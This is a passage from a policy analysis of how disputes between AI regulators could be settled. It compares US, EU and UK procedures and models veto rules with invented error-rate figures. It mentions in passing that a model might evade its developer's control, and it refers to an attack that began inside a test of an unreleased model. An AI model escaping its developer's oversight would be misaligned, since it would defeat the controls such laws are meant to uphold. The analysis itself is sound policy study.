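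The voting rules initially favour Commerce. In most cases the Operating Committee's chair can approve a licence even if State, Defense and Energy all object. They can outvote Commerce only after appealing. This keeps routine cases moving, but it gives the first decision to the department whose job includes promoting exports.

The exporter cannot ship while the departments argue, so delay costs it money but does not increase the danger. The same timetable would suit a disagreement about a model that a developer has not yet released. In the hospital case, the model is already running, and 90 days of appeals would prolong exposure to the attack by 90 days. An AI law that copied the procedure would need a much shorter timetable for models in use, or a rule about whether they can keep running during appeals.

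### The dispute over 5G near airports

In 2021 and 2022, two American regulators with no such procedure nearly disrupted air travel across the country. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies for commercial use, decided in 2020 to auction a band for 5G mobile phones. Aircraft use a nearby band for radar altimeters, which measure height above the ground and help pilots land in poor visibility. The FCC concluded that a gap of 220 megahertz between the two bands would prevent interference.

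The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was not convinced, and in December 2020 it and the Transportation Department asked for the auction to be postponed. They sent the request through the Commerce Department office that represents federal agencies on radio matters, but the office did not pass it on. The auction raised about $81 billion, most of it from Verizon and AT&T.

The FAA had authority over landings, which the FCC did not, but it had none over phone masts. In December 2021 it therefore prohibited certain landings in poor visibility wherever 5G signals might interfere. Verizon and AT&T had already postponed their launch from 5 December to 5 January. They first refused the Transportation Secretary's request for another delay, then agreed to wait until 19 January. The day before the launch, after airlines warned of mass cancellations, the companies also agreed to leave some masts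 near airports switched off.

A few foreign airlines still cancelled flights. Within about ten days, the FAA had cleared roughly 90% of the American commercial fleet for most low-visibility landings at the affected airports. The phone companies kept some limits until July 2023 while airlines fitted better altimeters.

No aircraft crashed, partly because two companies cooperated when they could have refused. They had paid tens of billions of dollars for their licences and wanted to use them, but neither wanted to be blamed for an accident. An AI developer facing a safety body and a health regulator might be less willing to cooperate, particularly if a rival was about to release a similar model.

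The dispute also lasted longer because the evidence came late. The FAA needed to know where the masts were and how strong their signals would be, but the companies supplied much of that detail only in the last weeks. If technical evidence had been due in 2020, before the auction, the FCC could have changed the licence terms before anyone had paid for them.

### Five votes out of seven

The Endangered Species Committee is an arbiter designed for disputes in which the potential loss, a species' extinction, is irreversible. The US Endangered Species Act generally forbids federal agencies to carry out or approve projects that would endanger a protected species' survival. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that the Act prohibited finishing the nearly complete Tellico Dam in Tennessee because the dam threatened a small fish, the snail darter. Congress then created the committee to decide when such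 a project may go ahead anyway.

The Endangered Species Committee includes six senior federal officials, among them the head of the EPA and the Secretary of the Interior, who chairs it. Representatives of the affected states share a seventh vote. An exemption needs at least five of the seven votes and a finding that the project has no reasonable alternative, that its benefits clearly outweigh those of protecting the species, and that it matters to the region or the nation. The agency must also not have committed resources irreversibly to the project while the question was open, which prevents it from building before it seeks an exemption.

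Requiring five of seven votes, rather than four, prevents more wrong approvals but also blocks more justified projects. Suppose that each member has a 30% chance of wrongly supporting a project that should not go ahead, and that they judge independently. One official deciding alone would approve it 30% of the time, a simple majority of seven about 13% of the time, and five of seven only about 3%. If each member has a 70% chance of recognising a justified project, the five-vote rule refuses it about 35% of the time, compared with 13% for a simple majority. This trade-off is worthwhile when a wrong approval would cause permanent loss and a refusal would only delay the benefit.

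The President appoints all the federal officials and the state representatives, so in practice the members do not judge independently and are likely to make the same mistakes.

The committee has rarely made a decision. In 1979 it unanimously refused an exemption for the Tellico Dam and granted one, with conditions, for the Grayrocks Dam in Wyoming. Congress ordered Tellico completed later that year anyway. In 1992 the committee voted 5–2 to allow 13 of 44 proposed timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived. The next year a federal appeals court held that White House staff could not lobby the members in private, and the Clinton administration dropped the request.

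President Trump ordered the committee in January 2025 to meet at least every three months. On 31 March 2026 it exempted oil and gas operations in the Gulf of Mexico, after the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, found that national security required it. The threatened animals there include Rice's whale, of which perhaps 50 survive. Under the Act, the committee "shall" grant an exemption after such a finding, so the members did not have to weigh the harm to the whale against the benefits of oil production.

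A similar committee for AI could require five of seven votes before a developer could publish a model's weights over the safety body's objection. The Gulf decision suggests that legislators should examine any national security exception closely. Governments already describe frontier models as a security matter, so such an exception could cover nearly every case the committee was meant to hear.

### How the European Commission settles national disagreements

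The EU's AI Act has an arbiter for disputes between countries. A national market surveillance authority that finds an AI system in breach of the Act gives the firm at most 15 working days to correct it. If the firm fails to act, the authority can restrict the system or order it off the national market, and must tell the Commission and the other member states.

Other national authorities and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the case involves a prohibited practice. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If anyone objects, the Commission must consult the authority and the firm under Article 81 and decide whether the measure was justified within six months of the original notice, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. Every country must follow a measure the Commission upholds, and the authority that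 imposed it must withdraw it if the Commission rejects it.

Meanwhile the restriction applies in the country that imposed it. A Dutch authority that finds a dangerous hospital product can protect Dutch patients at once, and the rest of the EU can wait for a fuller examination. This gives national authorities a reason to act on early evidence, because a mistake would affect only one market for a limited time.

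The procedure comes from older EU product safety law and settles disagreements between authorities that do the same job. It was not designed for a dispute between the AI Office and a health authority. The Commission would also be a poor arbiter there, because the AI Office is part of it.

### Two American departments and one developer

In the United States, two departments acted against Anthropic in 2026 without a common procedure. In February Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", so the Pentagon and its contractors risked legal liability if they used its models, as Francis Fukuyama explains in Persuasion. In June the Commerce Department imposed the export restrictions described earlier. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Anthropic halted access to two models on 12 June, the government lifted the restrictions on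 30 June, and access returned the next day.

Fukuyama thought the Pentagon's decision was political, because Hegseth had called the company too "woke". He attributed the later shift towards regulation to security officials who feared what the newest models could do to government computers. The Commerce Department then let Anthropic give its Mythos 5 model to "trusted partners" that wanted to find weaknesses in their own systems. Fukuyama concluded that nobody could tell who had final authority to make rules for AI, or on what basis.

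The export-licensing timetable would not have helped, because it applies only to licence applications. Commerce was imposing a new restriction and the Pentagon was deciding whose products to buy, and each department could lawfully act without the other.

The June suspension showed that the US government can take a model offline quickly, but the blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the improvised way it did so damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He would prefer a formal power to stop a model immediately, followed by a quick challenge in court. Because informal negotiations ended the suspension, there was no ruling on how dangerous a model must be to justify one, and the next dispute will have no precedent to draw on.

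### Who could stop a model under the bills before Congress

Several bills would replace this improvisation, and they would give the decision to different people. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give it to the Commerce Secretary. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. The order would require a finding that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

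The Secretary would also hear about problems sooner than under an earlier draft. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. Developers would have to report three of the four kinds of incident even if nobody had been harmed.

A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the department would first have to consult Commerce and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could pay $20 million a day. However, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents that occur outside structured testing. The July attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed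 two days before the bill was introduced, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

If Congress passed both bills as they stand, Homeland Security and Commerce could each order the same model stopped. Homeland Security would have to hear Commerce's objections but could overrule them. The Kill Switch Act's duty to consult covers only Homeland Security's orders, so it would not apply if Commerce stopped a model that Homeland Security was using to defend power stations.

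Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would avoid that conflict by having a judge rule on requests from a single department. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains that only Commerce could seek a halt to a model's development, deployment or internal use, and that it would have to do so in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. No other department, agency or official could order a halt. Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

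Critics thought this would make a dangerous model harder to stop. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* includes an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that Commerce would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The judge would owe the department's view no deference and would have to consider the harm a halt might do to the developer. Calvin also read the draft as preventing states from suspending models. That would matter because eight states suing OpenAI have asked a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

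Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less hostile, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He also gave the best argument for the weaker version, that those are the two powers a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. The Pentagon's action in February gave Anthropic an obvious reason to worry about such abuse, though the company also has a commercial interest in being hard to shut down.

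Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied on 18 October. He compared the procedure to the one for urgent dangers at work, where the Labor Secretary can ask a federal judge to intervene. The comparison supports his case more than thezvi acknowledges. A judge can issue an order lasting up to five days without first hearing from the employer, so a court can act quickly if the law allows this. But the workplace law does not require proof of a billion-dollar risk.

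Cimino added that the draft would leave the government's export controls in place. If he is right, the draft would stop other departments from suspending a model, but Commerce, which has the most power over Anthropic, could still avoid the judge by repeating what it did in June.

Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws, review the risk thresholds, and propose stricter requirements for the evaluators, whom developers would choose and pay. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called its wording on state laws "not precise enough". By contrast, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the draft covered too many firms and could hurt start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). Anthropic had not presented a final version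 by 22 October, and two weeks later Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described an early, private draft.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed an approach between these positions. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) writes that the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could then challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would have a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophe. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary might also be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps. By mid-September, the senators had published no text and had not agreed on how much power the government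 should have.

| Proposal | Who can order a stop | Role of other agencies | When a judge is involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | They can advise | Presumably if the developer sues |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | It must consult Commerce and intelligence officials | Presumably if the developer sues |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | They cannot suspend a model | Before the stop |
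| Senate talks | Government, for releases | Undecided | If the developer challenges the decision |

The last column shows what happens to the model during the dispute. Under Anthropic's draft, it keeps running until the judge rules, while under the other three proposals it stops or stays unreleased unless a judge intervenes.

None of these proposals was close to becoming law at the start of December. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by late September. Cruz said in November that he hoped for agreement in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats won both chambers that month, and Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, so far without Obernolte's support. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version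 would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one.

### Britain's new Cabinet committee

The AI Cabinet Committee that Andy Burnham announced on 30 November could become an arbiter of disputes between regulators, though he did not set it up as one. 10 Downing Street says its purpose is to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. The announcement includes no procedure for regulators to refer disputes to the committee.

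The committee's authority would also vary with the regulator. Its decisions bind ministers and, through them, the organisations they control. AISI is part of a government department, and Britain's medical devices regulator is an agency of the health department, so the committee could probably settle a dispute between them. Ofcom, the FCA and the Information Commissioner's Office are independent by law, so the Prime Minister can urge them to agree with AISI but cannot normally tell them what to do about a particular firm.

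Giving the committee power over independent regulators would take an Act of Parliament. It would also affect how the regulators work, because if ministers could settle any dispute about AI, a company that disliked Ofcom's position would have good reason to lobby ministers and encourage another regulator to object.

### Choosing between a minister, a committee and a court

| | Minister | Committee | Court |
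|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Days or weeks, unless the law sets a deadline | Hours for a temporary order, months for a full case |
| Expertise | Depends on advisers | Members can bring their own agencies' knowledge | Depends on evidence from the parties |
| Independence | Low | Depends on who appoints the members | High |
| Accountability | Answers to Parliament or the President | Members can blame each other | Publishes reasons, and a higher court can correct them |

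Ministers can decide quickly, which is most useful in an emergency, but ministers who promote AI may be reluctant to stop it. If a minister settles a disagreement between regulators, publishing the safety body's advice on the same day as the decision would let voters see whether the minister followed it.

Committees bring more knowledge to the decision, since each member can consult a department that has studied the problem. They are slow unless the law requires them to act quickly, as the export order does. They can also seem independent when they are not. For example, the president chooses everyone who casts the Endangered Species Committee's seven votes.

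Judges are the hardest of the three for a government to pressure, and they have to give reasons for their decisions. But they are less suited to deciding whether a 3% rate of dangerous answers justifies shutting down hospital software, because there is no accepted legal limit to compare it with. Courts are better at checking whether a minister or committee followed the required steps, as the appeals court did in the spotted owl case.

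A court also hears only the parties to the case. If the hospital dispute arose under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would argue for stopping the model, the developer would argue for keeping it running, and the health regulator would not be a party. The judge would have to consider the harm a halt might do, but would probably learn about the patients from the lawyers for the developer, which has its own reasons to keep the model running. A law that sends such disputes to a judge should therefore give the affected sector regulators a right to be heard, even if the judge has only a few hours.

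## Whether a veto suits catastrophic or irreversible risk

If each regulator could block a model alone, the most cautious one would always prevail, and regulators would rarely need a minister, committee or court to settle their disputes. This veto would prevent some disasters, but it would also keep a useful model off the market whenever one regulator objected without good reason. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often regulators would block safe models or allow dangerous ones, and how much harm each mistake would do.

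### Two regulators and 10,000 models

The figures in this example are invented. A safety body and a health regulator each review 10,000 models before release, of which 100 are dangerous and 9,900 are safe. Each regulator overlooks the danger in 20% of the dangerous models (a *missed danger*) and objects to 10% of the safe ones (a *false alarm*). Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

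If either regulator can stop a release, a dangerous model reaches the market only when both miss the danger. That happens 4% of the time (20% of 20%), so 4 dangerous models reach the market. But a safe model now needs clearance from both regulators, which it gets 81% of the time. The other 19%, or 1,881 safe models, stay off the market.

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
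| Either regulator can stop a release | 4 | 1,881 |
| One regulator decides alone | 20 | 990 |
| A release stops only if both object | 36 | 99 |

The regulators are equally competent in all three rows. Changing only the rule multiplies the dangerous releases by nine, or the wrongful stops by 19.

A safety body with a restraint veto but no stop power falls in the last row. Suppose the health regulator can stop a model, and the safety body can only forbid the health regulator to act, which it does whenever it believes a model is safe. A model is then stopped only if the health regulator objects and the safety body agrees, so 36 dangerous models are released. If the health regulator decided alone, only 20 would be released. Legislators who copied the PRA's veto to add caution would therefore nearly double the number of dangerous releases. The PRA can use its veto only on narrow grounds, so a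 faithful copy would do less damage, but it could still only prevent stops.

The result is the same if the safety body has a stop power and another regulator can veto its orders.

### How much a disaster must cost

Letting either regulator stop a release, instead of leaving the decision to one decision-maker, prevents 16 dangerous releases and causes 891 more wrongful stops. The change is worthwhile if one dangerous release does more harm than about 56 wrongful stops (891 ÷ 16).

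The same comparison works for other figures. Let p be the share of models that are dangerous, m the rate of missed dangers and f the rate of false alarms. The second regulator catches a danger that the first missed in a share p × m(1 − m) of all reviews. It stops a safe model that the first had cleared in a share (1 − p) × f(1 − f). Letting either regulator stop a release is therefore best when

cost of a dangerous release ÷ cost of a wrongful stop > (1 − p)f(1 − f) / [p m(1 − m)].

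If a wrongful stop costs £10 million, a dangerous release has to cost more than about £557 million. The £557 million is an average over all dangerous releases, many of which may never lead to an attack. If only one in 20 does, the average attack has to cost more than about £11 billion.

The break-even ratio depends heavily on the share of models that are dangerous. If that share is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the ratio rises from 56 to about 562. Nobody knows the share for frontier models, so two well-informed officials could use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

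With two equally good regulators, leaving the decision to one of them is never the best rule. Requiring both to object, instead of one, allows the release of 16 more dangerous models and 891 more safe ones, which is again about 56 safe models for each dangerous one. Either regulator should therefore be able to stop a release if releasing a dangerous model is more than 56 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. Below that ratio, both should have to object.

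This changes when one regulator is better at detecting danger. Suppose the safety body misses 10% of dangerous models and the health regulator misses 50%, while each still wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Acting alone, the safety body lets 10 dangerous models through. Letting the health regulator stop models too would prevent 5 of those releases but add 891 wrongful stops, or 178 for each release prevented. Requiring the health regulator to agree to each stop would instead avoid 891 of the safety body's wrongful stops but release another 45 dangerous models, or about 20 stops avoided for each additional release. If a dangerous release is as bad as between 20 and 178 wrongful stops, the government should let the safety body decide alone.

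In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) compared two ways of approving projects in organisations whose members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a *hierarchy*, every level must approve a project, while in a *polyarchy*, any one unit can approve it. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones. Two regulators who can each stop a release form a hierarchy in this sense, although neither is senior to the other.

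A second review also takes staff. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, included the cost of evaluation when they worked out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require. If a government splits one team of specialists between two regulators, and each then misses 45% of dangers instead of 20%, about 20 of every 100 dangerous models get past both. A single regulator with the whole team would let through about as many dangerous models and wrongly stop half as many safe ones.

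### When both regulators make the same mistake

Two regulators who rely on the developer's tests will often miss the same danger. If each has a chance m of missing a danger, and the correlation between their misses is r, the chance that both miss it is m² + r × m(1 − m). The correlation is 0 when their errors are independent and 1 when they always err together.

If the correlation between the two regulators' misses is 0.8, the chance that both miss a dangerous model rises from 4% to 16.8%, and about 17 dangerous models are released instead of 4. False alarms may be less correlated, because they often come from each regulator's own concerns. The health regulator may worry about a wrong dose while the safety body worries about a cyberattack. If the correlation between false alarms is only 0.2, the two regulators still stop 1,703 safe models.

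Compared with one regulator deciding alone, the second veto now prevents about 3 dangerous releases and causes 713 more wrongful stops. To justify it, a dangerous release must be about 223 times as harmful as a wrongful stop, four times the earlier ratio of 56. In general, correlation multiplies this break-even ratio by (1 − correlation in false alarms) ÷ (1 − correlation in misses). If the two correlations are equal, the ratio stays at 56, but the second regulator prevents fewer dangerous releases and causes fewer wrongful stops than it would if the regulators' errors were uncorrelated.

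Correlated misses also make agreement between regulators less reassuring. After one regulator has cleared a model, the chance that it is dangerous is about 1 in 450. A second, independent clearance reduces the chance to about 1 in 2,000. If the misses are correlated as in the example, the second clearance reduces it only to about 1 in 490.

*When Consensus Acquits*, a study of collective verdicts, argues that a unanimous vote to convict can be less trustworthy than a divided one if someone may have captured the judges. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as acquitting the accused when the judges voted unanimously to convict. AI regulators need not go that far, but they should count two clearances based on one developer's data as little more than one.

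A government may therefore gain more from independent tests than from another veto. If the health regulator commissioned its own tests and the correlation between the two regulators' misses fell from 0.8 to 0.4, about 10 dangerous models would get past both instead of 17, with no change in the number of wrongful stops.

### Releases that nobody can undo

A regulator that wrongly blocks a model can approve it a month later, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. This difference can justify a delay even when a release looks beneficial on average.

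*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) works out the argument for the case of land development. A government that preserves a wilderness can still build on it later, but building is irreversible. If the government expects to learn more about what the land is worth, preservation has extra value because the government can still act on what it learns. *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) develops a similar idea. Economists call this extra value *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

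Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing a model is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −100 if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 5%. Releasing it now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

A three-month delay would reveal for certain whether the model is dangerous, but the lost benefits would reduce the value of a safe release from 10 to 9. If the developer waits and releases the model only when it is safe, the expected value is 0.95 × 9, or 8.55.

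| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Release now, with no possibility of recall | 4.5 |
| Wait, learn the truth, release only if safe | 8.55 |
| Release now, with a recall that limits the loss to 5 | 9.25 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then release | 3.55 |

Waiting nearly doubles the value of an irreversible release. But if the developer runs the model on its own servers and can switch it off, an immediate release is better with these figures as long as a recall would keep the loss below 19. A veto before release is therefore much easier to justify for published weights than for a model that customers reach over the internet. However, recalling a model cannot undo an attack that someone has already carried out with it.

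The last row shows why a veto needs to be paired with tests. A delay in which nobody learns anything only postpones the benefits and leaves the danger unchanged. The tests don't have to be perfect. If the regulator's tests miss 20% of dangers and stop 10% of safe models, as in the earlier example, waiting is still worth about 6.7, compared with 4.5 for releasing immediately.

Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Some information about AI does arrive that way. Before the public has access to a model, testers can find out whether it gives usable help with an attack. Other dangers may appear only when thousands of people use the model in ways no tester thought of, so a long delay would reveal little about them. A developer can learn about those dangers by first giving a few hundred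 customers access while keeping the weights to itself.

The argument for delay is strongest when the choice is all or nothing, as it is with publishing a model's weights. It depends on more conditions when someone can choose how much to release. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument holds more widely than economists had recognised, but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from the present to the future, as patients waiting for a treatment might well be.

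Stopping a model can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD makes this point about investment, since a company that buys equipment with only one use cannot easily convert it to another. In the hospital case, the health regulator could argue that a patient's death during an overnight shutdown is as permanent as any harm the safety body fears. Option value supports the safety body's case much more strongly before hospitals adopt a model than after they depend on it.

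### Whether stopping is the safe choice

In the example with 10,000 models, a wrongful stop causes only a modest loss of business, but some stops would do far more harm. If a model would have helped researchers find a new antibiotic six months sooner, stopping it leads to the deaths of patients who needed the drug during those months. A model that finds software flaws could also help a hospital repair its systems before an attacker breaks in.

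In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, rejected strong versions of the precautionary principle, which hold that governments should regulate an activity even if nobody can show that it is likely to do significant harm. He argued that every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A regulator that tried to avoid all risks could therefore neither approve an AI model nor block it.

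His objection shows that stopping a release is not always safe, but a large enough potential disaster would still justify a veto. The cost of a wrongful stop should include the harm from delayed medicines and weaker defences. If that cost is £100 million instead of £10 million, either of two independent regulators should be able to veto a release only when a dangerous one would cost at least about £5.6 billion.

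A veto prevents less harm if a foreign developer might release a similar model anyway. If the chance of that is 50% and the foreign release would do the same harm, stopping the British release prevents only half of the expected damage, so the break-even ratio doubles from 56 to about 111. With the correlated errors described above, it rises to about 446.

But a few months' delay can help even if a rival eventually releases a similar model, because hospitals and water companies can use the time to repair the flaws such a model would expose. They could do this faster if the developer gave them early access, as Anthropic did when it supplied Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Restricted access keeps some of the benefit that a complete ban would lose, and the developer can withdraw access if a partner misuses the model.

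### Whether regulators act on what they find

The error rates are also based on the assumption that a regulator who sees signs of danger always objects. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, challenged the equivalent assumption about juries. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote decides the verdict only if all the others vote to convict. A doubtful juror may reason that eleven convinced colleagues have probably seen something she missed, and vote with them. If every juror reasons this way, unanimity protects innocent people less than it seems to. In their model, a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent person.

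If either of two regulators can stop a release, both must agree to let a model out, like a jury that must be unanimous. Suppose the health regulator finds signs of danger. On that evidence alone, the chance that the model is dangerous is about 7.5%, because most models that show such signs are safe. But the health regulator's objection changes the outcome only if the safety regulator has cleared the model, and when only one of them finds signs of danger, the chance is about 1.8%. Officials who think releasing a dangerous model is 30 times as bad as wrongly stopping a safe one would object at 7.5% but not at 1.8%.

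The regulators would stay silent only if they considered a dangerous release less harmful than 56 wrongful stops, the same threshold as before. If both consider it worse than that, an alarmed regulator should object even if it expects the other to disagree. But if they value the harm differently, one may withhold information the other would want. A health regulator that considers a dangerous release as bad as 30 wrongful stops may not report a fault that a safety body would have wanted to know about, because the safety body considers the release as bad as 300.

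Regulators can also talk to each other before they decide, unlike the jurors in the original model. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds either limited communication or the possibility of a mistrial to that model. Under certain conditions, jurors then have good reason to vote honestly, and unanimity produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. A regulator's objection often works like a mistrial, since the developer can fix the AI system and resubmit it.

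Laboratory volunteers voted strategically to some extent in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). Each was in a group of three or six and received private evidence about the right answer. When the group had to be unanimous, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own evidence favoured innocence. The theory predicted individual votes well but group decisions less accurately. The volunteers also had no careers at risk, unlike an official who has to explain why a hospital lost its software.

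Officials' fear of blame could do more harm than strategic voting. Suppose each regulator finds 80% of dangers, as before, but its officials are too afraid to report half of those they find. Each regulator then fails to stop 60% of dangerous models. Even if either regulator can block a release, 36 of every 100 dangerous models are released, as many as under the laxest rule when officials always report what they find.

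### How many regulators should have a veto

Britain has at least 13 regulators with an interest in AI. If each had a veto and their errors were independent, they would together stop about 75% of safe models at the error rates in the example. Most of those vetoes would add little safety, because moving from two vetoes to three would already cut dangerous releases from 4 to fewer than 1, leaving the other ten regulators almost nothing to catch.

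In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the general problem the *unilateralist's curse*. When several people can each take an action for the common good, the person who most overestimates its value is the one who acts. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm.

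The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any member of a group can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where one of five permanent members can veto a resolution that the other four support. In their model, each person's estimate of an action's value contains a random error. If the action's true value is one standard deviation of that error above zero, each person has a 16% chance of thinking it harmful. But with four veto holders, the chance that at least one will block it is about 50%.

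One suggested remedy is for each veto holder to consider that it may be the most pessimistic, and to object only when it estimates that the outcome would be clearly bad. The calculation behind this advice assumes that large gains are as likely as large losses, but a model that could help shut down a country's water supply may have no benefit of comparable size. Where catastrophe is possible, a regulator should therefore discount its own pessimism less than the calculation suggests.

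A majority vote also performs well in their model. Suppose three regulators review each of the 10,000 AI models, with the original error rates and independent errors, and two must object to stop a release. They let through about 10 dangerous models and stop 277 safe ones, making fewer errors of both kinds than one regulator deciding alone. The majority vote also does better than giving each of two regulators a veto, unless a dangerous release is more than about 250 times as harmful as a wrongful stop. Three independent reviews would be expensive, though, and the advantage shrinks if all three regulators rely on the same tests.

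Bostrom and colleagues admit that lone dissenters have often done good, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, treats this admission as a reason to reject their conclusion. Lone vetoes have also done good. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, which was sold in other countries and caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. But people remember a refusal that prevented a disaster more easily than one that delayed a useful drug, so famous cases are a poor guide to how many vetoes a system should have.

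Bostrom and colleagues also point out that the unilateralist's curse can be useful if it offsets a bias in the opposite direction. That may apply to AI. If five developers could each publish the weights of a similarly dangerous model, the most optimistic of them would decide for everyone. A regulator with some bias towards stopping releases could partly correct this.

Too many vetoes can do damage even if no regulator makes a mistake. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, analyse an *anticommons*, a resource that several people can each prevent others from using. In their example, drivers need a green ticket from one person and a red ticket from another to use a car park. Suppose the car park would attract 120 cars if it were free, and demand falls steadily to zero at £12. A single owner would earn the most, £360, by charging £6 and admitting 60 cars. With two ticket sellers,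 each does best by charging £4. The driver pays £8, only 40 cars enter, and the sellers earn £320 between them. With five sellers, 20 cars enter and total revenue is £200. Revenue falls because each seller ignores what a higher price takes from the others.

Regulators seldom charge for permission in this way, but each can add to the conditions the others impose without bearing the extra burden itself. If three regulators each require six weeks of tests, one after another, the developer must wait 18 weeks to release a model, even if no regulator wanted so long a delay. Buchanan and Yoon mention an investor in Sardinia who needed permits from a tourist board, a hotel agency and a wildlife agency. They acknowledge that officials don't set out to maximise income and may need a reason to refuse, and that environmental agencies have prevented some harmful projects. Their model is a better argument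 for making regulators test at the same time than for taking away the safety body's power to stop a release.

### Whether a catastrophe can have a price

The break-even formula requires a figure for the harm of a dangerous release. For an attack that poisons a city's water, that figure would combine deaths, illness and lost trust in public services, and people would reasonably disagree about it. They may not need to agree exactly. If a wrongful stop costs £10 million and estimates of the average harm range from £5 billion to £500 billion, even the lowest estimate is well above the £2.2 billion break-even point for the two regulators with correlated errors. But if only one dangerous release in 100 leads to an attack, the range becomes £50 million to £5 billion. That range includes the break-even point, so whether a veto is justified depends on whose estimate the government accepts.

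Treating the harm as infinite would not help regulators decide which models to stop. Any capable model has some small chance of contributing to a disaster, so regulators would have to stop them all. They would also have to allow any model that had a small chance of preventing a disaster. Sunstein nevertheless accepts in *Paralyzing Principle* that spending money to guard against a small chance of complete disaster can make sense, as it does for terrorism.

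Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends the narrower rule of taking precautions against the worst outcomes when a catastrophe is possible. Two of his three reasons support giving the power to stop a model to a body with some protection from ministers. The first is that people sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe is. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 10 million deaths equals 10,000 deaths on average, but it may not feel like it. The second is that politicians may delay without good reason when precautions cost money now and the benefits come much later.

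His other reason is the distinction between *risk*, where people can estimate the probabilities, and *uncertainty*, where they cannot. A government facing uncertainty could compare the worst outcome of each choice and pick the least bad. In a dispute about publishing weights, waiting another month may at worst delay research by a month, while publishing may at worst permanently increase the number of people who can attack a water network. This comparison favours a veto, at least while testers are still learning something useful.

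In the hospital case, both choices could kill people, so comparing worst outcomes gives no clear answer if the regulators cannot tell which would kill more. They would have to look for a third option, such as blocking the model's help with cyberattacks while keeping the functions the hospitals need, and test the block before relying on it.

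## Writing a rule for AI disagreements and testing it on a case

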